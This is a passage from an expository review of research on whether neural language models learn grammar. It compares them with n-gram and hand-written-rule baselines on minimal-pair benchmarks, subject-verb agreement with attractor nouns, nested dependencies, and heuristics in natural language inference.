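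The second baseline is weaker because its LSTMs had already been trained on ordinary text and may have learned some syntax from it. It still shows that the effect can appear when the extra training contains no syntax, which is enough to undermine the original inference. Both baselines produced smaller effects than the original experiment, and the n-gram models' effect was more than ten times smaller. But Prasad and colleagues had not said how large an effect would count as evidence of syntax, so the baselines passed by their criterion. Kodner and Gupta suspect that word order and word similarity together account for the whole of the original effect, but they did not test a system that had both cues and no syntax.

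### Small baselines against BabyBERTa

Large minimal-pair benchmarks raise the same worry, since scripts generate their sentences from templates. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) examined BLiMP and a simpler, related benchmark called Zorro. Philip Huebner and colleagues built Zorro in 2021 to test BabyBERTa, a small network they had trained on about five million tokens of transcribed speech to children. BLiMP contains many words that such a model would not have seen in training. Zorro covers 23 paradigms and 13 phenomena, and its makers used only whole words from BabyBERTa's vocabulary and balanced their frequencies across three training corpora (*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, 2025).

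Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on the same child-directed speech as BabyBERTa. One used words, and the other used only part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb". They also wrote a simple rule for each paradigm by hand. The average percentages were:

| System | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model, tags | 57.59 | 37.93 |
| 5-gram model, words | 63.44 | 50.72 |
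| BabyBERTa | 78.91 | 60.72 |
| Hand-written rules | 93.97 | 84.35 |

On average BabyBERTa clearly beat both 5-gram models, but at least one of them did better on 11 of Zorro's 23 paradigms and about a third of BLiMP's 67. In one BLiMP set, the model must prefer *Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne* to the same sentence with *herself* in place of *she*. The 5-gram word model got every pair right, while BabyBERTa got 43.6%. Success on that set can't be evidence that a model has learned a grammatical rule about reflexive pronouns, since a model can succeed just because *that herself* is a rare sequence.

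Another argument by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues is less convincing. They counted a pair as correct if either of two 5-gram models got it right. This combined score was 83.43% on Zorro and 68.32% on BLiMP, higher than BabyBERTa's on both. They admit that the comparison is unfair but still take the high score as a sign that the paradigms test surface properties. Two people guessing independently would score 75% on average by the same measure.

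They also argue that Zorro is much easier than BLiMP because a 5-gram model reached 78.91% on it, but their detailed results show that this was BabyBERTa's score. The 5-gram model scored 63.44%, close to the 61.2% that the much better-trained 5-gram model of Warstadt and colleagues reached on BLiMP. The scores of the hand-written rules are better evidence that Zorro is the easier test.

### One paradigm worked by hand

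Some of the rules are very simple. Picking the sentence whose third-last word is *the* completely solves a Zorro set on island effects. In another set, looking for *more* or *fewer* is enough. For several BLiMP paradigms, the rule is to choose the shorter sentence. On BLiMP pairs like *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*, choosing the sentence with an even number of words ending in *-s* gives the right answer about 80% of the time.

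The Zorro set on agreement across a prepositional phrase shows this in more detail. Its first sentence is *the lie on the foot is flat*, where *lie* is a noun. The hand-written rule checks whether the second word ends in *-s* and whether the third-last item, counting the full stop, is *are*, *were* or *do*. It accepts a sentence if both are true or neither is. Only the first sentence in this table comes from Zorro, and the others are variations on it.

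| Sentence | Second word ends in *-s* | Third-last item is *are*, *were* or *do* | Rule | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the lie on the foot is flat .* | no | no | accept | yes |
| *the lie on the foot are flat .* | no | yes | reject | yes |
| *the lies on the foot are flat .* | yes | yes | accept | yes |
| *the feet on the table are flat .* | no | yes | reject | no |
| *the big lies on the foot are flat .* | no | yes | reject | no |

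The rule scores 98.4% on this paradigm, and its only errors come from *feet* and *children*, plurals that do not end in *-s*. Adding an adjective, as in the last row, would make the rule fail for every regular plural, but the template has no place for an adjective. The rule uses only two fixed positions in a sentence whose structure never changes, without identifying phrases, the subject or the verb.

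Both 5-gram models scored exactly 50% on the same paradigm, while BabyBERTa scored 72.85%. The noun *lie* is four words before *is*, so a 5-gram can just include both. But if *lie on the foot is* never appears in the training text, the model uses shorter sequences that leave out the subject. A person who has seen the template can solve this paradigm without grammar, but a 5-gram model trained on text cannot.

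### What the simple systems fail to explain

People who credit models with linguistic knowledge can reply that simple cues do not explain the harder items. Warstadt and colleagues compared BLiMP pairs such as *Ron saw that man* and *Ron saw that men* with pairs that add an adjective before the noun, as in *that nice man*. The adjective lowered the 5-gram model's accuracy by 35 points on average, because its training data contained far fewer of the three-word sequences. The neural models' accuracy fell by only three to five points.

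The contrast was also clear in sentences with an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's, such as *The sisters who met Cheryl bake*. The 5-gram model scored far below chance on these sentences, while all three neural models stayed above chance, though GPT-2 scored 22 points lower than on sentences without an attractor. The first-noun rule from the previous section would still solve these items, so the results rule out short word sequences as the explanation but not every rule based on word order.

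This defence does not apply to BabyBERTa. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found that it scored 29% on BLiMP's pairs like *A sketch of lights doesn't appear* and 35.6% on those with a relative clause. The 5-gram word model trained on the same speech scored 26.2% and 28.3%. The two models fail in nearly the same way, as one would expect if BabyBERTa relied on nearby words. GPT-2, which was trained on far more text, shows a different pattern of results, so a baseline that explains a small model's scores may explain very little about a larger model's.

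Models trained on small amounts of text have improved since then. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, review the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train good models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The best scores they report on BLiMP are 81% and 86%, not far below the human score of 88.6%. But a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored only 65% on PoSH-Bench, a benchmark of minimal pairs that test constructions used in arguments about inborn grammar. On the benchmark's questions, GPT-2 hardly did better than chance, whatever the size or content of the training text.

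The hand-written rules are also problematic as rival explanations because people wrote them after seeing the test, often one rule per paradigm, and anyone can fit a fixed set of sentences this way. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim that models use such rules, although they say it is difficult to rule out completely. Models seem unlikely to use most of the rules. A language model isn't trained on the templates of a minimal-pair test, so it can use a shortcut only if ordinary text taught it to give the right sentence a higher probability. Nothing in ordinary text would teach a model to prefer sentences whose third-last word is *the*.

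N-gram models are a fairer comparison because they also learn from text. Template regularities are a more serious problem when an experiment trains a model on template sentences before testing it, as the priming study did. The extra training can teach the model whatever distinguishes one template from another.

If one hand-written rule about two word positions gives the right answer for nearly a thousand pairs, those pairs are close to being a single test item with different words in it. A high score on them shows that a model handles many nouns and verbs in one sentence structure, but it is little evidence that the model handles other structures.

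### Sentences from linguists instead of templates

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a more varied collection, the LI-Adger dataset. It contains 519 sentence types, 300 from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. Jon Sprouse and colleagues wrote eight sentences of each type by hand, avoiding the implausible combinations that templates produce, and asked large numbers of native speakers to rate them.

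The ratings are on a scale, so they also show how big a contrast is. *John tried to win* averages 1.45 standard deviations above the mean rating, and *John tried himself to win* averages 0.87 below it. The dataset marks *Sarah accurately counted the change* as unacceptable, but people rated it 1.21, almost the same as *Sarah counted the change accurately* at 1.23. A minimal-pair test would penalise a model that had no preference between these two sentences, although people have hardly any either.

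Vázquez Martínez and colleagues arranged the sentences into 2,391 minimal pairs and found that every neural model was further from human accuracy on these pairs than on BLiMP. A trigram model, which predicts a word from the two before it, did about as well as BabyBERTa when they scored it with a measure that corrects for word frequency and sentence length. The trigram model had trained on 100 million words, roughly twenty times as many as BabyBERTa, which trained on child-directed speech, so this comparison is less even than the one with the 5-gram models.

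Another test did not depend on choosing between two sentences. Each sentence type had eight examples with the same structure but different words, so a judge who responds only to structure should rate them about the same. Human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations within a type. The most consistent neural model, a version of BabyBERTa trained on Wikipedia, varied by 0.451, and the others by 0.518 to 0.554. Larger and better models were not more consistent.

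This is a real difference between models and people, but it may not be a difference in grammar. Word frequency affects probability, so even a model with perfect grammar would give the eight sentences different scores. The trigram model, which has no grammar, varied by only 0.331 with uncorrected scores, closer to people than any of the neural models, but by 0.599 with corrected scores, more than any of them. The test is not a good test of grammar if a model without grammar can come out either most or least human depending on the scoring.

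Because the LI-Adger sentences are varied, they are also useful for fitting probes, and Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used them to fit one to each of 25 models. For each model, they averaged the activations over the grammatical sentences and over the ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then tested whether position along that direction separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP, which they had not used to fit the probes.

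The probe succeeded on a paradigm if it beat probes fitted with shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. It succeeded on 13.4% of BLiMP's paradigms in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94.0% in a model with 14 billion. Li and Kim argue that templates can't explain this, since the sentences used for fitting had no common template and came from a different source. The argument is strong against shortcuts like the third-last word, because a probe can't learn a quirk of BLiMP's templates from sentences in a linguistics journal. It is weaker against cues that both collections share. In a later experiment, about 11% of probes fitted on BLiMP itself also separated sentences that differed in properties such as plausibility or truth instead of grammar, while 56% carried over between grammatical contrasts.

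## Subject-verb agreement and misleading nouns

In *The athletes near the bike know the way*, the verb *know* agrees with *athletes*, the head of the subject (the noun that the rest of the subject phrase describes), not with the attractor *bike*. Sentences like this have become a standard way to test whether people and language models rely on heuristics or grammar.

### Four rules for one verb

The sentence about the athletes has four versions, since each noun can be singular or plural. The table shows which verb form four different rules choose in each version, with a cross for each mistake. The frequency rule always picks *know*, which is about twelve times as common as *knows* in The Pile, a large text collection, according to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025). The last two rows are extra sentences in which the athletes appear in a clause inside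 a larger sentence.

| Start of the sentence | Most frequent verb form | Nearest noun | First noun | Head of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The athlete near the bike* | know ✗ | knows | knows | knows |
| *The athlete near the bikes* | know ✗ | know ✗ | knows | knows |
| *The athletes near the bike* | know | knows ✗ | know | know |
| *The athletes near the bikes* | know | know | know | know |
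| *The coaches said the athlete near the bikes* | know ✗ | know ✗ | know ✗ | knows |
| *The coach said the athletes near the bike* | know | knows ✗ | knows ✗ | know |

On the four original versions, the frequency rule and the nearest-noun rule both score 50%, the same as guessing, but they fail on different sentences. Telling them apart therefore requires the scores for each version, not just the average. The first-noun rule and the head rule give the same answers on all four versions.

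*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) includes sentences that separate the first-noun rule from the nearest-noun rule, such as *The bankers knew the officer smiles*. The first-noun rule fails on this sentence, but the nearest-noun rule passes because *officer* is right next to its verb. The last two rows of the table have both an earlier noun and an attractor, and only the head rule gets both rows right.

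### Most agreement is easy

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. They trained a small LSTM on 9% of these sentences to predict, from the words before the verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong on 0.83% of new sentences.

They also trained networks on only the nouns in each sentence, in their original order. The error rate was 4.2% with common nouns alone and 4.5% when pronouns and names were included. Nouns are therefore enough to predict the correct form of about 95% of the verbs in Wikipedia, largely because many sentences are short and the subject is often right next to the verb.

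The harder sentences, in which the last noun before the verb was an attractor, were more informative. On these, the nearest-noun rule was wrong every time by definition, the noun-only networks were wrong 40 to 46% of the time, and the full network was wrong only 5 to 7% of the time. With four attractors in a row, the full network's error rate reached 17.6%, while the noun-only networks' rates went as high as 84%. The full network must have been using the words between the nouns.

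The network seems to have relied heavily on small grammatical words. Its error rate was 3.2% with one attractor and no relative clause. The rate rose to 9.9% when the attractor was in a relative clause that began with a word like *that*, and to 25% when the clause had no such word, as in *The landmarks this article lists here are*. The network also seems to have misread some words. For example, it predicted a plural verb in *The ship that the player drives has a very high speed*, which contains no plural noun, possibly because *drives* can also be a plural noun.

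All of these networks were trained specifically to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. Linzen and colleagues also trained a same-sized LSTM as an ordinary language model, and it did much worse. It chose the wrong verb form 6.78% of the time overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google language model with about a billion parameters was wrong 28.5% of the time after a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that networks need more direct training than next-word prediction to learn agreement.

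Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) reported the opposite in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. Their LSTM language model was far smaller than Google's, but they had tuned its training settings carefully. It greatly outperformed Google's model on the 2016 sentences and came close to the network trained specifically on agreement. They did not establish which difference in training mattered most. The 2016 failure therefore reflected the particular networks tested rather than a general limit on learning from text.

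### Sentences without meaning

A model can also get agreement right by using meaning. In *Dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*, it could pick *bark* because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove this cue, Gulordava and colleagues made nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. They took real sentences with at least three words between the two agreeing words, and replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same class and grammatical form. *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. The model had to give *finds* a higher probability than *find*.

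They made nine nonce versions of each original sentence in four languages. The table gives the average accuracy of their five best LSTMs.

| Language | Original sentences in the test | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on nonce versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| English | 41 | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1% | 88.8% |

A conventional 5-gram model scored only 43 to 62% on the nonce versions, so familiar word sequences don't explain the result. Gulordava and colleagues asked native speakers of Italian to choose the verb or adjective form in the Italian sentences. The speakers' accuracy fell from 94.5% on the originals to 88.4% on the nonce versions, about as much as the LSTMs' did. People and networks also made some of the same mistakes. In the Italian for "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both tended to make *pedestrian*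 agree with *rules* instead of *orchard*.

The English result is less solid than it looks from the average, because it comes from only 41 original sentences and two constructions, on which the LSTMs performed differently. When a clause separated the subject from its verb, accuracy dropped from 89.6% on the originals to 68.7% on the nonce versions, so in English the LSTMs probably got considerable help from meaning or familiar word combinations. In Italian, accuracy on the same construction hardly changed.

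### Misleading nouns before the subject

Attractors usually stand between subject and verb. Chaves and Richter (2021), in *Look at that! BERT can be easily distracted*, put the extra nouns before the subject, where they should be even easier to ignore. In one of their sentences, *The engineers handling the asbestos removals from our buildings said the lawyer ___ upset*, the subject, *lawyer*, is right next to the blank. The nearest-noun rule therefore gives the correct singular verb, while the first-noun rule gives a plural one to match *engineers*.

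BERT always chose the correct verb in simple sentences like *The lawyer ___ upset*. When two or more clauses came before the subject's own clause, BERT no longer reliably favoured the singular verb after a singular subject. Two sizes of GPT-2 favoured the correct form in every condition.

BERT handled *was* and *were* well and had trouble mostly with *become*, *get*, *look* and *sound*. A second experiment made the sentences harder by moving the missing verb's subject to the front of its clause, as in *it was the cousin who people believe I think you said you thought ___ upset*. This clause followed an opening with its own long subject. The table gives accuracy on the most difficult version.

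| Verb | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| *be* | 80% | 100% |
| *seem* | 68% | 100% |
| *sound* | 65% | 87% |
| *look* | 56% | 82% |
| *get* | 53% | 92% |
| *become* | 50% | 72% |

People scored 77% on these sentences with *be*, about the same as BERT. Chaves and Richter had no human scores for the other verbs. Still, a speaker who knows that *cousin* needs *was* also knows that it needs *seems*, so BERT's drop in score from one verb to another is hard to explain with a single rule about subjects. Chaves and Richter suggest that the cause may be frequency, because sequences like *X said Y seems* are 100 to 1,000 times rarer in large text collections than *X said Y is*.

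### Does agreement depend on the verb?

If a model's accuracy varies this much between verbs, a test that uses only a few verbs can give the wrong impression. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, found that some sentence templates in standard tests use only verbs such as *like*, *hate* and *love*. They compiled a list of 3,562 verbs and tested each model on the roughly 1,000 of them whose two forms were both single tokens for it. They then calculated two scores. The first is the percentage of verbs whose correct form is more probable than the wrong one, and it measures whether a model can conjugate any verb at all. The second is

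Σ P(correct forms) / (Σ P(correct forms) + Σ P(wrong forms))

summed over the same verbs. It measures how often the model would produce a correct form if it were writing freely.

Suppose English had only the verbs *be* and *exist*, and that after *The keys to the cabinet* a model gave *are* a probability of 0.6, *is* 0.1, *exist* 0.1 and *exists* 0.2. A test that used only *be* would score the model at 100%. Counting both verbs equally gives 50%, because the model prefers the wrong form of *exist*. The share of probability on the correct forms, *are* and *exist*, is 0.7/1.0, or 70%.

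The results for the largest GPT-2 show the same kind of gap.

| Sentence type | Standard test | Every verb counts equally | Weighted by the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | 100% | 86% | 90% |
| Clause after a verb like *knew* | 89% | 65% | 96% |
| Prepositional phrase before the verb | 96% | 76% | 84% |
| Relative clause with *that*, subject missing | 97% | 77% | 82% |
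| Relative clause with *that*, object missing | 99% | 89% | 95% |

Part of the gap may come from ambiguity rather than errors in agreement. GPT-2 uses only the preceding words, and after *The officer* the word *experience* could be a noun, as in *The officer experience is overwhelming*. BERT uses the whole sentence, but one version still scored only 67% on clauses after verbs like *knew* when every verb counted equally. Newman and colleagues found that scores fell by up to 40% on verbs the models rated unlikely in the sentence. A model mostly avoids those verbs when it generates text, so its text can make it look better at agreement than it is.

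Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, investigated where this dependence on verbs comes from. They compared three explanations: the model could follow the agreement rule perfectly, regardless of word frequency; it could only memorise which subjects and verbs appeared together in training; or it could learn the rule but sometimes misclassify a word as singular or plural. They trained BERT from scratch on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia so that they would know exactly what was in its training data.

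Memorised subject-verb pairs cannot explain BERT's performance. Its error rate was 17.6% on nonce sentences whose subject and verb had never occurred in the same training sentence, against 15.6% for pairs it had seen. A system that looked up memorised pairs would have been wrong half the time on the unseen ones. Wei and colleagues also made their nonce sentences a stricter test than earlier ones by removing contexts with other clues to number, such as *two* or *their dogs*.

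But BERT did not follow the agreement rule perfectly either. When the correct verb form was at least 16 times as common in the training text as the wrong one, it got 2.2% of nonce sentences wrong. When the wrong form was at least 16 times as common, it got 62.5% wrong, which is worse than guessing. For example, *combat*, which is also a noun, occurs 102 times as often as *combats*.

A verb form that is more common than its competing form also tends to be common overall, so Wei and colleagues tested the two effects separately. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, put back a fixed number, and trained a new BERT each time. When the singular and plural forms were equally frequent, agreement errors fell steadily as the verbs became more frequent. When they held the frequency of the correct form constant, errors rose as the competing form became more frequent.

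Probes suggested that these errors have different causes. BERT's activations often did not show whether a rare verb's form was singular or plural, and these failures accounted for most of the agreement errors. BERT needed roughly 10 to 100 examples of a verb before it could classify its forms. This fits a learner that has the rule but applies it to misclassified words. When one form was much more common than the other, however, BERT still chose the more common form, even though the probe could identify the verb's number just as well. Wei and colleagues could not tell whether frequency was overriding the rule in these cases or BERT lacked the rule.

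*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) extends the test from unseen pairs to unseen nouns. In sentences with attractors, it replaces the subjects with *wug* and *wugs*, so the models cannot rely on having seen the subject with a particular verb. As the title indicates, it supports the view that models generalise rather than rely on memorised pairs.

### Two agreements at once

Some sentences contain one subject-verb pair inside another. In *The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids the farmer*, the outer pair is *son* and *avoids*, and the inner pair is *girl* and *loves*. The ability to handle such nesting is central to Chomsky's view of language, so these sentences make a demanding test.

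Earlier work had found that an English LSTM used only two of its 1,300 units to carry number across long distances. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) reasoned that so few units could handle only one long agreement at a time, and predicted that an LSTM would fail on the inner verb when one agreement is nested inside another. As predicted, an Italian LSTM did worse than chance on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number, but it got the outer verb right more often than not, even though that verb is further from its subject.

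Sixty-one Italian students had to spot agreement errors in the same types of sentence. They also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed slightly above chance (p = 0.028).

Transformers did better at first. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 in English. The largest was almost perfect on both verbs in sentences like *The keys that the man holds are red*. But when they added three words, all four models fell below chance on the inner verb if the first and last nouns were plural and the inner subject was singular, as in *The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red*.

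An example of that condition is *The keys that the man near the cabinets holds*. The first noun and the nearest noun are both plural, and the plural form of an English verb is usually the more common one, so all three cruder rules in the first table predict *hold*. When the number of every noun is reversed, frequency favours the correct answer, and GPT-2 did not fall below chance. One would expect this pattern from a model that weighs several cues, although Lakretz and colleagues did not test that explanation. The models stayed above chance on the outer verb, but the first-noun rule always gives the correct answer there.

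The comparison with people is less fair than the title suggests. The Italian students had 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions and were told after every answer whether it was right, while GPT-2 got no practice. Andrew Lampinen objected to this difference in 2024. Millière reports that Lampinen found that even after training, people seem to perform near chance the first few times they meet the difficult structures. Much of the human advantage may therefore come from practice during the experiment. The tasks also differed, since the students had to notice a wrong verb and GPT-2 had to choose between two forms.

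### Phases of learning

Most of the studies so far tested models that had finished training. Testing the same model at many points during training shows whether it relies on heuristics first and drops them later.

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 on 181 megabytes of Wikipedia text, each from a different random starting point, and tested them every 100 steps. They separated congruent sentences, in which the nouns are all singular or all plural, from incongruent ones, in which an attractor differs from the subject in number. On sentences with a relative clause inside the subject, the models scored above chance overall but never on the incongruent sentences alone, so they were passing the test with heuristics that work only when the nouns match. With a prepositional phrase instead, they barely reached chance on incongruent sentences.

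A larger GPT-2 trained on 40 gigabytes of text scored above 75% on the incongruent sentences in the same tests. It had both more parameters and more training text, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

Evanson and colleagues also compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children. In 46 of the 48 models, agreement improved first in simple sentences, then in questions and finally across relative clauses, the same order in which children begin to produce these sentence types. But a model counted as having learned a sentence type once it scored above 55%, and on relative clauses, its score on congruent sentences alone could lift it past that threshold. The children had produced relative clauses in conversation, so the shared order is weak evidence that the models and children had learned the same thing.

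Michaelov and Arnett tracked the early steps more closely, using versions of the Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. There are ten versions of each size, trained from different random starting points. At first the models preferred the more common verb form. They chose *is* over *are* almost every time, whatever the subject, and plural forms like *know* over *knows*. A model at this stage gets both sentences about plural athletes right and both about a singular athlete wrong.

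In the second phase, which lasted from about step 128 to step 512 for *is* and *are*, the models started to predict the verb form from the word just before it. Accuracy rose sharply on *The athlete near the bike knows* and fell from a high level on *The athletes near the bike know*. Accuracy then improved in all conditions until the end of training.

Most of this was not visible in the average score, which hardly changed until steps 256 to 512. The frequency rule and the nearest-noun rule each get about half of the sentences right, so a model can switch from one to the other without a visible change in its average.

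Michaelov and Arnett link these phases to earlier findings that Transformers first learn how common single words are, then pairs of words, then triples. In support of this explanation, the second phase came later for verbs that the Pythia models split into two tokens, such as *admires*. Predicting the ending of these verbs from the preceding noun requires looking two tokens back.

They call the study exploratory, and it covers only English sentences with a prepositional phrase. The word before the verb in these sentences is always the nearest noun, so the second phase could reflect attention to the previous word or to the nearest noun. The final improvement is also ambiguous, because the first-noun rule gives the right answer in every sentence.

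### Comparison with human attraction errors

People also make mistakes like *The key to the cabinets are on the table*, which psychologists call agreement attraction. Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller described these errors in 1991, and many of the model experiments copy their design. Since people who make these errors still know the agreement rule, it is more useful to ask whether models make the same errors in the same sentences than whether they make errors at all.

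One influential theory explains attraction as a failure of memory. As *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) describes it, a reader who reaches *are* searches memory for a noun phrase that is both plural and the subject. Neither noun matches fully, since *key* is singular and *cabinets* isn't the subject. Sometimes the reader retrieves *cabinets* because it partly matches, and doesn't notice the error. On this account, the reader uses the grammatical structure, but the search is unreliable.

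The theory also covers a case that the nearest-noun rule can't explain. People sometimes overlook the mistake in *The players that the teacher encourage*, where the nearest noun, *teacher*, is singular and the misleading noun, *players*, comes earlier. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) compared the surprisal of several Transformers with human reading data on such sentences. Most of the models reproduced the main human effect but also predicted many effects that people don't show. For example, nearly all the models predicted that a mismatched noun would make some correct sentences easier to read, whereas the theory predicts it would make them harder. The study concludes that these models don't explain human attraction in such relative clauses.

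People make many more agreement errors with plural attractors than with singular ones. The LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained in 2016 showed only a slight difference, while the four GPT-2 models showed a clearer one. But the difference may not have the same cause in GPT-2 as in people. Frequency could explain GPT-2's preference for plural verbs, since the plural form of most English verbs is more common than the singular. It can't explain the human error *The key to the cabinets are*, because *is* is about two and a half times as common as *are*.

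Relative clauses also affected people and the 2016 LSTM differently. Bock and Cooper Cutting found in 1992 that speakers make fewer errors when the attractor is in a relative clause than when it is in a prepositional phrase, as if the clause boundary protected the subject. The LSTM made three times as many errors when the attractor was in a relative clause beginning with a word like *that* as it did in sentences without a relative clause, although the sentences came from Wikipedia and were not matched in other respects.

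Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023), in *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, varied how close the attractor was to the verb. The attractor *journalists* is right next to the verb in *The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs* and further away in *The writer who knows the journalists the most climbs*. They tested English speakers, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model and a T5 model trained to correct grammar. All of them did worse with the closer attractor, but the two models dropped to near chance, while people still mostly answered correctly. The researchers excluded 20 of their 54 participants, some for scoring below 70% on the main task, which would tend to make people look better. The results for all 54 were consistent with those for the remaining 34, so the exclusions probably don't explain the difference.

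## Which rule a model learns when the data fit several

Suppose someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a *blick*. The word could mean "triangle" or "blue thing", and a learner's guess will depend on whether they go by shape or colour. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) uses this example to explain inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data.

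Every learner needs an inductive bias, because any finite set of examples fits many rules. A network that has seen only sentences like *The keys are here* has no evidence on whether the verb agrees with the subject or with the nearest noun. To find a network's bias, researchers train it on ambiguous data like this, in which the heuristic and the linguistic generalisation always give the same answer. They then test it on conflict items, in which the two give different answers. Because the training data fit both rules, the network's answers show which kind it is biased towards.

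### Word overlap and inference

Training data can be nearly ambiguous by accident. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They described three heuristics that usually give the right label on the pairs they apply to in MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 labelled sentence pairs.

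| Heuristic | What a sentence supposedly implies | A wrong inference | MNLI pairs that fit | MNLI pairs that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | *The doctor was paid by the actor*, so *the doctor paid the actor* | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | *The doctor near the actor danced*, so *the actor danced* | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause inside it | *If the artist slept, the actor ran*, so *the artist slept* | 1,004 | 58 |

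The counts for lexical overlap include those in the other two rows. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the heuristic, because 133 of them have a negation only in the first sentence (*I don't care* does not imply *I care*). A model could handle those with an extra rule about negation and keep the heuristic.

HANS, the test set that McCoy and colleagues built, has 30,000 pairs from 30 templates. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. They trained BERT and three smaller networks on MNLI, and BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On HANS, all four networks were almost always right when the heuristics were right, but mostly scored below 10% when the heuristics were wrong, where guessing would score 50%. In those cases, BERT reached 49% on clauses after words like *if*, but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as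 *The judge called the lawyer* and *The lawyer called the judge*.

BERT must be able to tell subjects from objects to some extent, since it does well on subject-verb agreement. McCoy and colleagues therefore blamed the training data, MNLI, which has few examples showing that the difference matters for inference. They retrained the networks with 30,000 extra pairs in the style of HANS, and scores on HANS rose sharply. Some of the improvement was probably superficial, though. When the extra pairs included passives only in invalid inferences, BERT scored 0% on valid ones, such as inferring *the actor helped the authors* from *The authors were helped by the actor*. It had apparently replaced one heuristic with another, that a passive sentence never implies its active counterpart.

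These results are from 2019, and larger models soon did much better. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) compared two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on much more text. They trained each model on MNLI and tested it on the lexical-overlap part of HANS after one and six passes through the training data.

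| Model | Passes | Accuracy where the heuristic is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT, base size | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT, large | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT, large | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa, base size | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa, base size | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa, large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa, large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% |

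Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic as the difference between the last two columns, which shrinks with model size and with longer training. The difference can shrink without the model getting better at the task. The smaller BERT's average across the two columns is about 50% after one pass and 53% after six, so it stopped relying on the heuristic without learning the task. The larger RoBERTa learned it, with an average of 96%.

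Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs hardly registered any of this. For the smaller RoBERTa it rose from 85.9% to 87.1% between the first pass and the sixth, while accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs rose from 9.7% to 76.8%. Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from rare exceptions, because their main advantage in predicting text was on improbable sentences. Overlap still misled every model they tested on a harder task, recognising paraphrases. The best one was right on only 42% of misleading pairs, such as *Can a bad person become good?* and *Can a good person become bad?*

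### Moving the first auxiliary or the main one

English questions allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can control every training sentence. There are again two possible rules, moving the first auxiliary in the sentence (a helping verb such as *does* or *can*) or moving the auxiliary of the main clause. They give different questions when the subject contains a relative clause with its own auxiliary. From *Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle*, the main-clause rule produces *Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?* and the first-auxiliary rule produces *Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?*

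McCoy, Frank and Linzen generated simple sentences from a vocabulary of 75 words. In every training question, the main auxiliary was also the first one. Statements with a relative clause in the subject appeared only in a copying task, so that the networks would encounter the sentence type without its question form. The researchers then tested whether the networks began their questions with the main auxiliary. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) uses a related design, training networks on 100,000 ambiguous examples and testing them on 10,000 conflict items.

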